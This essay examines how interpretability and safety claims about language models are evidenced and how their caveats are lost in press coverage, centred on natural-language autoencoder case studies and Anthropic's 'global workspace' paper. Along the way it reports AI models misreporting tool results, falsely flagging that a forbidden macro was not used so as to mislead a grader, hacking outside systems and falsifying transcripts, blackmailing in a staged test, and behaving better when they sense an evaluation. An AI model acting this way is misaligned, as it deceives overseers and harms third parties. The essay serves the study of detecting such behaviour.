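In the calculator case, ordinary behavioural testing had already found that Opus 4.6 misreported tool results, so that finding does not depend on NLAs. Interpretability added only the reassuring explanation, which depends on evidence from the model's internals. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe the scope well, including the system prompt and the rigged answer, but they do not give a detection rate for deceptive planning or say how often the explanation would hold for other misreported results. A risk judgement that treated the behaviour as harmless because of this explanation would therefore rest on one transcript.

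The system card for Claude Mythos Preview provides a second case. During training, the model had to complete a task without using macros. It used one anyway and added a flag to its script saying that it had not. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the NLA descriptions suggest that the model saw the flag as "a trick to mislead the grader", though its written output contained no such reasoning.

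This is an existence claim, so it needs no coverage figure. The broken rule and the false flag are visible in the script, but the motive is harder to establish. The researchers concede that a verbalizer could infer more than the activation contains. A capable language model given the information "used a macro, declared no macro" might supply a motive, as a human reader would.

Their supporting experiment used a different model and an artificial prompt. Opus 4.6 had to name an odd number while its system prompt stated that even numbers earned a reward, and it almost always gave an even one. When the researchers edited the NLA descriptions to turn the reward into a penalty and steered the model to match, it gave odd numbers much more often. This supports the claim that NLA descriptions can capture information about rewards that affects behaviour, but it does not confirm the motive in the Mythos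 transcript. The researchers also report that the experiment did not seem to replicate through Anthropic's public interface.

The paper also comes closer to measuring a detection rate than these two cases suggest. Automated agents used NLAs to investigate the model from the 2025 auditing game, which had a planted reward-hacking objective. With NLAs, the agents could identify the root cause without access to the model's training data, while sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. But an NLA reading a layer just before the model's midpoint revealed the objective, while one reading a layer two-thirds of the way through showed only individual symptoms. The Opus 4.6 NLA in the paper's tests also reads a layer two-thirds of the way through. Opus may store such information at a different depth, but if its NLA showed no hidden objective, that result would need the caveat that an NLA at the same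 relative depth missed one in another model.

Incident reports put more weight on what a model was trying to do. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated with Redwood Research. Henry's blog post *Unread, Not Unreadable* (2026) reports that the words "activation", "interpretability" and "mechanistic" appear nowhere in METR's 91-page report or OpenAI's own 51-page report. METR and Redwood worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts and "did not have the ability to query" the main model involved.

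METR stated the limits of its evidence more precisely than is usual for interpretability claims. The agents had looked for ways to falsify their transcripts, and METR found small falsifications in roughly 7% of those it evaluated. It could not rule out more convincing ones that it had missed. The overall account depends on what the agents wrote. Henry argues that this is a reason to develop ways of reading activations in such cases, while granting that current tools are immature.

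Anthropic has published several assessments of its own incidents. Its *Alignment* page lists one on recent cybersecurity incidents and another, dated 9 October 2026, on unintended actions during evaluations and internal use. Lindsey says such investigations "often hinge on what a model was 'thinking' when it acted". If so, missing a representation could change the conclusion, so a detection rate matters more in these investigations than in a case study.

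*Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, relays Nathan Calvin's criticism of a letter that Anthropic sent to Congress. The letter attributed incidents in which Claude hacked outsiders to misconfiguration, "rather than evidence of misaligned goals", and the company later walked it back. Misconfiguration explains how a model could reach real targets, but it doesn't rule out bad goals, which are a separate question about the model's internals.

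OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a behavioural approach that uses fixed tests, observation of models in training and use, and AI agents that try to provoke misbehaviour. It gives the limitations of each method and calls all of them proxies, because nobody can test a model in every situation. It also reports a surprising result. Models that often reasoned about what a test was for respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, which counts against a simple correction for evaluation awareness.

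### What critics ask for and what laboratories do

The table sets the four norms beside the practices in these papers and incident reports.

| Norm | What critics ask | What laboratories do | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say how much is left unexplained | The share of behaviours, features or computations examined (Barez and colleagues) | Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give reconstruction scores and say that long transcripts have to be sampled | The share of safety-relevant information that survives in the text |
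| Separate a hypothesis from a tested mechanism | Numbered assumptions, each with a test (Lin and Liu) | Anthropic checks NLA readings against attribution graphs, steering and training data | A check of the claim about intent, as well as the easier claim beside it |
| Report failed searches | A public record of failures (Lan and colleagues) | Google DeepMind published its negative results; Anthropic reported a patch that had no effect | A detection rate and a false-alarm rate beside each reassuring result |
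| Do not generalise from a few examples | A scope statement that names untested conditions (Mechanistic Validity) | Anthropic labels notes as preliminary and presents case studies as single cases | A limit inside the sentence that readers will repeat |

Laboratories meet the second norm best, at least in their research papers. The gap in the third row matters most for safety, because readers can check an alarming example themselves but have to trust the laboratory when it reports that a search found nothing.

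### Amodei's hopes and Nanda's warning

How much these gaps matter depends partly on what interpretability can eventually do. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, hoped for a "brain scan" that would be very likely to find a wide range of problems in a model, including tendencies to deceive or seek power. He wrote that he would "bet strongly" on a reliable version within 5 to 10 years. Anthropic's nearer goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

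Amodei cautioned that Anthropic had found only a small number of circuits, by hand. He thought it too early for governments to mandate "brain scans" of models because nobody could say what a law should require. He also wrote that Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, while even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more. That would be about 3% of a billion, or about 1.2% counting only the roughly 12 million live features in the largest dictionary.

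The 2027 goal is hard to check because "reliably", "most" and "problems" have no numbers attached. A testable version would specify a set of models with planted problems, a detection rate such as 90%, and a maximum rate of false alarms.

A course outline by MAIA, a student group at MIT, summarises a 2025 warning from Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind: interpretability "will never reliably catch deceptive AI" and should be one defence among several. Combining defences helps if they fail on different cases. If interpretability catches 60% of problems and behavioural monitoring catches 70%, together they miss 12% when their failures are independent, but 30% when every problem that escapes monitoring also escapes interpretability.

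Nanda repeated part of the concern in October 2026, after Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the company Goodfire, announced that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early language model, had one main meaning. In 2023 Cammarata could interpret only 1.7% of the model's neurons. Nanda replied in Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* that a complete picture will still be hard to guarantee, because a neuron with a harmless meaning could combine with another to contribute to a dangerous plan. GPT-2 XL has 307,200 neurons, so there are about 47 billion possible pairs.

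Even Anthropic's Chris Olah, who helped found the field, has raised the possibility that much of a network is "effectively unobservable dark matter" (quoted in Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*). By December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from full decomposition as its main aim. Amodei could still be right, because a tool could detect most problems without explaining the whole network, but measured detection rates are still well short of his goal. In AuditBench, the best set of tools found the planted behaviour in 58% of runs, and the main tool in that set did not read the model's internals.

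### Whether to make the standards formal

Formal standards are one remedy for untested explanations, and the assurance they give can vary. Lin and Liu propose listing assumptions, which lets readers see what the researchers took for granted. Tests on planted problems measure how often a method fails on those problems. A proof, like the one Joshi and colleagues cite for their type of sparse autoencoder, guarantees a result wherever its conditions hold.

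Chris Olah and Adam Jermyn defended exploratory work in *Reflections on Qualitative Research*, a March 2024 note on the Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic publishes its interpretability research. They suggested that qualitative observation may be more central to interpretability than to other fields. The work on Opus 4.6's Russian answers is a good example of such exploration. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that they could hardly have thought of the right question in advance. A rule requiring a registered hypothesis before anyone read the descriptions would have stopped them from noticing the pattern.

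The same case also shows why researchers need to test what they find through exploration. Until they found the faulty training data, the researchers had only suggestive descriptions from a tool that invents details. Olah and Jermyn's defence applies to how the researchers arrived at their hypothesis, but a safety team is not obliged to act on that hypothesis untested.

Another objection is that a checklist can create false assurance. The review *balancing rigor and utility* notes that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a misalignment rate of 0% in an Anthropic evaluation, apparently because the model recognised that it was being tested. That score would have met any checklist requirement for a measured result. Researchers looked further because they were suspicious of a perfect score. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda says Anthropic's interpretability work on this model influenced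 his own team's change of direction. The review uses the case to raise the question of how researchers following this pragmatic approach would notice that a proxy task had stopped measuring what they cared about.

A completed form can also be wrong, as Lin and Liu's own example was. But omitting the mistaken entries would not have made the claim any safer, and a reviewer can at least compare a written assumption with the results.

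The requirements should therefore depend on how people will use the claim. A preliminary note needs little more than a label saying that it is preliminary. When a laboratory argues that a model is safe because a search found no problems, it should have to report the detection rate, the false-alarm rate and the conditions it did not test, because other people will bear any harm if the search missed something.

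Some of the most useful requirements don't fit in a checklist. In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including Goodfire, which will analyse model internals, and Apollo Research, which will examine whether models could work covertly against their developers. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, quotes Apollo's terms. Apollo will state the limitations in both of its reports, "including questions we couldn't assess". OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how a removal affects its conclusions. Apollo can also report OpenAI's refusal to confirm something that Apollo learned from an employee.

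## What happens to the caveats in press coverage

Researchers have no agreement like Apollo's with the journalists who cover their work. An editor can cut a caveat without telling the researchers, and few readers will open the paper to find it.

On 6 July 2026 Anthropic published a paper reporting a "global workspace" inside Claude. The finding is useful to follow from paper to public because the researchers described its limits in detail and Anthropic released a post, a video and outside commentaries with the paper.

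### What the method measured and found

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) looked for concepts that Claude is in a position to mention, whether or not it does so. They built a tool called the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. It estimates how much a tiny change in the activations at one layer would raise or lower the score of each token, both at that point in the text and later. They averaged these effects over 1,000 samples of text:

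J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

Here h is the activation at the chosen layer and h_final is the activation at the end of the model. Multiplying an activation by J and converting the result into token scores gives a ranked list of words that the activation tends to make the model output.

The averaging filters out effects that depend on one context. Suppose a small change in one direction raises the score of "spider" by 0.4, 0.3 and 0.5 in three texts, and changes the score of "soup" by 0.9, −0.5 and −0.1. The averages are 0.4 for "spider" and 0.1 for "soup", so the lens links the direction to "spider", even though "soup" rose more in the first text.

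The J-space consists of the activations that are positively weighted sums of a few of these word directions, usually no more than 25. It accounts for at most 10% of the variance in any layer.

In one experiment, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. "Soccer" ranked high in the lens just before the answer. When they replaced the "Soccer" direction with the one for "Rugby", Claude named rugby. To check whether the J-space mattered more than other activity, they split each concept's activation pattern into the part inside the J-space and the rest. The part inside typically accounted for 6% to 7% of the pattern's variance. They scaled both parts to the same strength and used each to swap in a different concept. The part inside the J-space put the new concept among the model's five likeliest answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the rest.

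The J-space also affected reasoning. Researchers asked Claude how many legs the animal that spins webs has, and "spider" appeared in the lens before Claude answered 8. When they replaced "spider" with "ant", Claude answered 6. But when they replaced "Spanish" with "French" while Claude was continuing a Spanish passage, it kept writing in Spanish. Claude also still wrote fluently after they suppressed the strongest J-space contents, but it struggled with complex reasoning.

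Gurnee and colleagues compare the J-space to the global workspace, an idea from a neuroscientific theory of consciousness. In this theory, many specialised processes run in parallel in the brain, and information becomes conscious when it enters a workspace that all of them can read. The comparison concerns access consciousness, the availability of information for reasoning, report and control of action. Phenomenal consciousness is what it feels like to be in a mental state. Philosophers disagree about whether a system could have one without the other.

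### The paper's main caveats

Gurnee and colleagues state at least seven limits that would change how someone understood or used the finding:

- They take no position on whether Claude has felt experience.
- They do not claim that language models reproduce the full architecture that the theory describes in the brain. Claude has no obviously separate input processors, and information passes through its layers once instead of circulating in loops.
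- The lens can name only concepts that correspond to a single token. "Prompt injection", for example, appears as two separate words.
- Some lists of words make no sense to the researchers, who have not measured how often this happens.
- They decided where the workspace ends, and where preparation of the next word begins, in a way they call "somewhat post-hoc".
- They are not comfortable claiming that reading the J-space is enough to monitor a model for misbehaviour. A harmful habit might become automatic and bypass it.
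- They mainly studied large production models and do not know how the workspace changes with a model's size.

The first three caveats are in the introduction, and the rest are in the discussion near the end of a very long paper. The title refers to "Language Models" in general, which conflicts slightly with the last caveat.

### How the caveats fared

The table compares four treatments of the finding. Anthropic's own summary is *A global workspace in language models* (2026). *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* collects three invited commentaries. The news coverage is Axios' *Anthropic says Claude has carved out its own space to ponder* and *Inside AI's mind*, a column by the technology entrepreneur Allen Au in the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard.

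"Opening" means the first two paragraphs of an article, or the abstract, introduction or opening summary of a commentary. The table records the most prominent place where each caveat appears in any of the three commentaries.

| Caveat | Anthropic's post | Commentaries | Axios | Au |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Felt experience not shown | Body | Opening | Opening | Body |
| Not the brain's full architecture | Body | Opening | Not at all | Not at all |
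| Single-token concepts only | Body | Body | Not at all | Not at all |
| Some results unreadable | Not at all | Body, as a warning about false positives | Not at all | Not at all |
| Boundary drawn afterwards | Not at all | Body, as a blurrier result in another model | Not at all | Not at all |
| Not enough for safety monitoring | Body, softened | Body | Not at all | Not at all |
| Effect of model size unknown | Not at all | Body, as doubt about other models | Not at all | Not at all |

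None of the caveats appears in the title of the post or in either news headline. This is a small, hand-picked sample, so it cannot show how the press as a whole treated the paper.

Anthropic listed five findings before giving the main caveat, that none of the results tells us whether Claude "feels anything at all". It returned to that question in a separate section near the end. It put the single-token limit in one of the last paragraphs. The researchers had refused to call the lens sufficient for monitoring, while the company called it "an imperfect tool" in a sentence expressing optimism about its ability to catch safety problems.

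Some claims in Anthropic's summary are also stronger than those in the paper. The company wrote that the discovery lets us distinguish decisions Claude made deliberately from those that happened automatically. Gurnee and colleagues wrote that this distinction is unclear for many practical tasks, and that they cannot predict whether an arbitrary computation will use the J-space.

Axios stated in its second paragraph that Anthropic "hasn't shown that Claude feels or experiences anything", giving the caveat more prominence than Anthropic's own post did. Axios also noted that the word "conscious" appears more than 200 times in the paper, though the company does not call its models conscious. Axios then presented the J-space as possibly key to detecting misalignment, without mentioning that the researchers do not consider it sufficient.

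Au explains only in his last paragraph that the findings do not show that Claude has feelings. He also writes that everything in the J-space "can be expressed in human words", which presents a limit of the method as a property of Claude. The lens can return only tokens, so it would have missed anything else. Au places the workspace at "roughly layers 38 to 92", but the researchers rescaled the layers to run from 0 to 100, so those numbers are percentages of the model's depth.

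Both news pieces include only the caveat about felt experience, which the experiments were not designed to test. They leave out the caveat about monitoring, which would be more useful to a safety team.

### Headlines and openings elsewhere

Many people read only a headline, or perhaps a few lines more. Tom's Guide's *'We can find what Claude is thinking, but not telling us'* took its main quotation from Anthropic's video, and Axios quoted the same sentence. The rest of the Tom's Guide headline said without qualification that Claude had "created its own brain space". Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic says it can read Claude's 'thoughts'* put the last word in quotation marks and attributed the claim to the company. The article's opening described a reasoning space that mirrors some of the processing of human consciousness, but did not distinguish processing from feeling.

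Hugging Face's *J-Space*, an explanatory article on the model-hosting site, asked near the start whether the work demonstrates subjective experience and answered "no". It added that the work "does not demonstrate the opposite either". That addition is just as important, because without it a reader could take "not shown" to mean "shown to be false".

The Chinese business site Huxiu asked in an article's headline whether the research really shows that Claude has an inner world. The article's summary begins with the point that function is not the same as subjective experience. But the site uses a different title for link previews, *Anthropic研究发现Claude内部自发组织出类人类意识机制的结构* (2026). People who see only a shared link therefore read that Claude has spontaneously organised a structure resembling the mechanism of human consciousness, and they don't see the headline's question.

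Huxiu also dropped a qualification from a safety result. In a staged test, Claude could blackmail an executive, and its J-space contained "fake" and "fictional". Anthropic reports that when the researchers suppressed such words, the model sometimes threatened blackmail. Huxiu wrote simply that it made threats. But Huxiu fairly complains that excitement about consciousness drew attention away from this test, which suggests that a model may behave well in an evaluation partly because it recognises that it is being evaluated.

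Specialist writers can overstate results too. In *No Space Like J-Space*, the newsletter writer thezvi used the verb "establish" to describe six consecutive experimental sections of the paper by Gurnee and colleagues, and again for the next part. Gurnee and colleagues more often write that they "provide evidence", though they occasionally use "established" too. Unicog's *A global workspace in language models*, a short notice from a French neuroscience laboratory, repeated the claim that researchers had found a "strikingly similar divide" in Claude, but the qualifications were in a linked commentary.

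In the newsletter *Mind the J-Space*, Ojha predicted that the public conversation would lose the distinction between access and felt experience and "sprint straight" to whether Claude has a mind. Axios, Huxiu and Hugging Face all kept the distinction near the top of their pieces, so the prediction was too pessimistic for at least some of the coverage.

### Whether the framing invited overreading

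The comparison with consciousness came from the paper, not from journalists. The paper begins by comparing the mind to an ocean, and its title contains the name of a theory of consciousness. Erik Hoel, a consciousness researcher, criticised both the publicity and the science in *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness*, published in The Intrinsic Perspective. He argued that, because of Anthropic's great reach, every small departure from neutral language has a large effect. He thought the publicity implied that felt experience was the only thing language models still lacked.

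Hoel's scientific objection is that the lens selects activity by how strongly it disposes a model to say words, so it measures something close to reportability. Researchers also rely on reports to judge what is conscious. If a theory equates consciousness with what a system can report, its predictions and the evidence for them come from the same source and can never conflict. He calls such a theory unfalsifiable and trivial. He adds that the boundary between the workspace and the output layers might have distinguished the J-space from plain reportability, but that the researchers drew this boundary after the fact.

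This objection is strong against treating the lens as a detector of consciousness, but weaker against the claim that the J-space carries intermediate steps of reasoning. The swaps could have failed to change answers, and the 5% result shows that equally strong activity outside the J-space mostly did fail to change them. Hoel himself calls the work an interesting paper about reportability and its possible use in multi-step reasoning.

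He also suggests that ambiguity about AI consciousness helps companies attract talented staff and encourages customers to form attachments. Huxiu also sees the framing as a commercial strategy. Neither presents evidence of what Anthropic intended, but readers can check the wording.

Dehaene and Naccache, who helped develop the modern version of the workspace theory, were much more favourable. They called the finding a landmark in consciousness research and thought that Claude showed many of the ingredients their theory requires. They also noted that Claude lacks the brain's self-sustaining activity, a body and a lasting memory of events. In their first draft, they objected that the paper had not shown ignition, the sudden all-or-none entry of information into the workspace. Anthropic then ran further analyses, which showed ambiguous information giving way to a single interpretation in later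 layers. Dehaene and Naccache still say that "ignition remains to be fully demonstrated".

Two of the main proponents of workspace theory give the caveat about felt experience less importance than Gurnee and colleagues do. In their theory, being conscious of something just means that it has entered the workspace, and they expect the supposedly separate problem of experience to disappear once scientists understand the processing. A journalist who reports that Claude "has a workspace but may not be conscious" is therefore taking a position that they question. To stay neutral, the journalist could write that the experiments concern access to information and that experts disagree about what this implies for experience.

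The third view came from Butlin, Shiller and colleagues, who study the possibility of consciousness in AI systems. They split the finding into three claims of increasing strength:

1. Some representations are available for report and reasoning.
2. Those representations form a single, unified stream.
3. The stream has the structure of the workspace that the theory describes.

They find strong evidence for the first claim, suggestive evidence for the second and an inconclusive case for the third. They note that the wide influence of J-lens directions could partly result from the method, because a lens designed to find directions that influence future words will tend to find influential ones. But they add that not everything those directions turned out to do was easy to predict. They consider the results the most significant evidence of consciousness that interpretability research has found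 in language models, but remain highly uncertain about felt experience.

Dehaene and Naccache disclosed that they had exchanged several rounds of questions with Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, some of which led to new experiments, and that they had used Claude to help write their first draft. They marked the passages about later findings in a different typeface, so readers can see which objections came first and how Anthropic responded.

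### Attempts to repeat the results

Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind wrote the third commentary after testing the method on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight model. Anthropic had given him an advance draft. In his summary, Nanda says that his group "replicated the core claims". The details are more mixed:

- Swapping concepts had a weak but positive effect on what the model reported.
- Instructions to think about something had moderate success in changing the lens's output.
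- Tests with other languages and with spelling mistakes worked.
- In questions that needed two facts, swapping the final answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate step. The questions may have been too easy to show whether the model used that step.
- Tests on poetry and arithmetic failed. Nanda thinks experimenter error or the weaker model could explain this.

Anthropic called this work a replication of "some of our findings", which is a more careful description than Nanda's own summary. In its post, Anthropic claimed that Claude chooses its rhyme before writing a line, but did not say how often. The failed poetry test bears on that claim, but one unexplained failure in a weaker model does not show that the claim is wrong about Claude or about other models generally.

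Nanda was convinced that models have some kind of internal working memory, but he took no strong position on whether it resembles a global workspace. He was less sure about the blackmail result. Suppressing words such as "fake" may only stop the model from writing them, which could change its later behaviour without revealing why it behaved well at first. He still expected a real effect, because the model originally made no threats even when it did not write that the scenario was staged.

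His group also found evidence of how much the single-token limit matters. Qwen's vocabulary contains single Chinese tokens for whole phrases, including one for "what does it mean". These tokens appeared in the lens when the model read puns, poems and other ambiguous sentences. An English vocabulary has no single token for such phrases, so the same lens could miss a similar process in an English-language model. The results are preliminary, and the group chose its example prompts by hand.

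The layered structure has less support. Gurnee and colleagues' main chart for Sonnet 4.5 shows three distinct blocks of layers, while Nanda's version for Qwen has four or five bands that partly overlap. Hoel cites another person's early analysis, which used Anthropic's code and found no sharp three-part structure in a range of open models, though he warns that it is not an exact replication. He also quotes the researchers' note that the transition is more gradual in some models and that sampling only some layers makes it look sharper than it is.

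### Evidence from health news

One finding cannot show whether the wording of a company's post affects news coverage. Researchers have studied this question in health news, where press releases play the same role.

Sumner and colleagues (2014), in *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, compared 462 press releases from 20 British universities with the original papers and with 668 news stories. They counted a statement as exaggerated if it went further than the paper.

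| Exaggeration | Press releases that had it | News stories that had it when the release did | News stories that had it when the release did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| More direct advice to readers | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| A stronger claim about cause | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| A stronger inference from animals to people | 36% | 86% | 10% |

Much of the exaggeration was therefore already in the press release. Exaggerated releases did not clearly get more coverage. The study was observational, so it cannot prove that journalists copied the exaggeration from the release. A researcher who overstates a result to the press office may also overstate it in interviews.

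Sumner and colleagues followed this up in 2016 with *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News*. They added releases from journals, for a total of 996 releases and 1,250 news stories. When a release contained a caveat, the odds of one appearing in the news were between nine and ten times as high. If 5% of stories would otherwise include a caveat, that increase in odds would raise the share to about 33%. Releases with caveats received no less coverage.

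*Claims of causality in health news* (Adams and colleagues, 2019) reports a randomised trial with 312 press releases from nine press offices. The researchers matched the headlines and main claims of some releases to the strength of the evidence, added an explicit statement about whether the study could show cause to others, and made both changes to a third group. The rest served as controls. The researchers then examined 2,257 news stories.

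Press offices did not always make the assigned changes. When Adams and colleagues compared the groups as assigned, 56% of news headlines matched the evidence in the group assigned aligned releases and 52% in the other. When they compared releases by what these actually contained, the figures were 60% and 32%. The second comparison was not randomized, so the larger difference may partly reflect other differences between the offices that made the changes and those that did not.

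Explicit caveats fared worse, appearing in only about 20% of news stories even when the press release contained one. Adding caveats did not noticeably reduce coverage; 53% of releases in the caveat groups reached the news, compared with 56% of the others. Bott and colleagues (2019) studied readers instead of journalists, and their paper's title states the result: *Caveats in science-based news stories communicate caution without lowering interest*.

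Together, these studies suggest that press coverage often drops a separate caveat, that it is more likely to keep caution written into the main claim, and that neither approach reduces attention much. The workspace coverage fits the first finding. Axios and Au's column both omit three caveats that Anthropic put in the body of its post, as well as all three that the post left out.

Some of this may not apply to AI. The health studies mostly examined peer-reviewed papers with errors that coders could recognise, such as inferring cause from a correlation. Coders would find it harder to judge when "thinking" becomes an exaggeration. A large AI company also reaches the public directly through videos and social media, and its findings concern a product it sells. The result about lost coverage probably applies, since a famous company has less reason than a university to fear that reporters will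 ignore it because of a careful sentence. A trial could test this by giving reporters different versions of the same AI announcement.

### What a research team controls

Researchers cannot write the headline, but they can write the sentences that reporters are likely to reuse. For the workspace finding, narrower versions might look like this:

| Original | Narrower version |
|---|---|
| Paper title: "Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models" | "Representations That Claude Can Put into Words Also Carry Steps of Its Reasoning" |
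| Video: "We can find what Claude is thinking, but not telling us" | "We can detect some concepts that Claude uses but doesn't write down" |
| Post: the lens is an imperfect tool that may catch safety issues | "The lens can flag a conversation for review, but finding nothing does not show that the model is safe" |

The new title stays close to the weakest and best-supported of the three claims Butlin and colleagues distinguish. It omits the connection to neuroscience, which motivated the experiments and interested many readers. The team could still explain that connection in the abstract, where there is room to say how the two kinds of workspace differ.

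The first paragraph of a public summary should contain the result and the one or two caveats most likely to change what a reader does. For this paper, one caveat could cover felt experience, because readers who see the word "conscious" will wonder about it, and the other could cover safety monitoring, because someone might rely on the tool for that. An opening might read: "We found a small set of activation patterns that Claude Sonnet 4.5 uses to report on concepts and to reason with them. Our experiments do not show whether Claude feels anything, and a model could misbehave without these patterns revealing it."

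An editor can delete a separate sentence such as "The lens misses some concepts", but would have to rewrite "The lens detects some concepts" to remove the limit.

People often share figures without their captions, so the scope should be written inside the image. The chart of three blocks could carry the label "Claude Sonnet 4.5, 25 sampled layers; boundaries look sharper than they are". The illustration of soccer turning into rugby could include the success rate across all categories. With J-lens directions, the new concept reached the model's top five answers in 88% of trials. The label should include the words "top five" so that readers don't think the model gave the new answer 88% of the time.

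Before publication, the team can show the title, opening and figures to someone outside the field and ask what they conclude. If the person says that Claude has feelings, or that Anthropic can now read all of Claude's thoughts, the team can still change the wording.

After publication, researchers can ask news outlets to correct clear errors, such as layer percentages reported as layer numbers. They are less likely to get a headline changed just because they think it is too strong. But they control their own post and can add dated notes next to the affected claims. For example, beside the sentence about rhymes, they could note that one outside group's poetry test failed in Qwen 3.6 27B and that the group has not established why.
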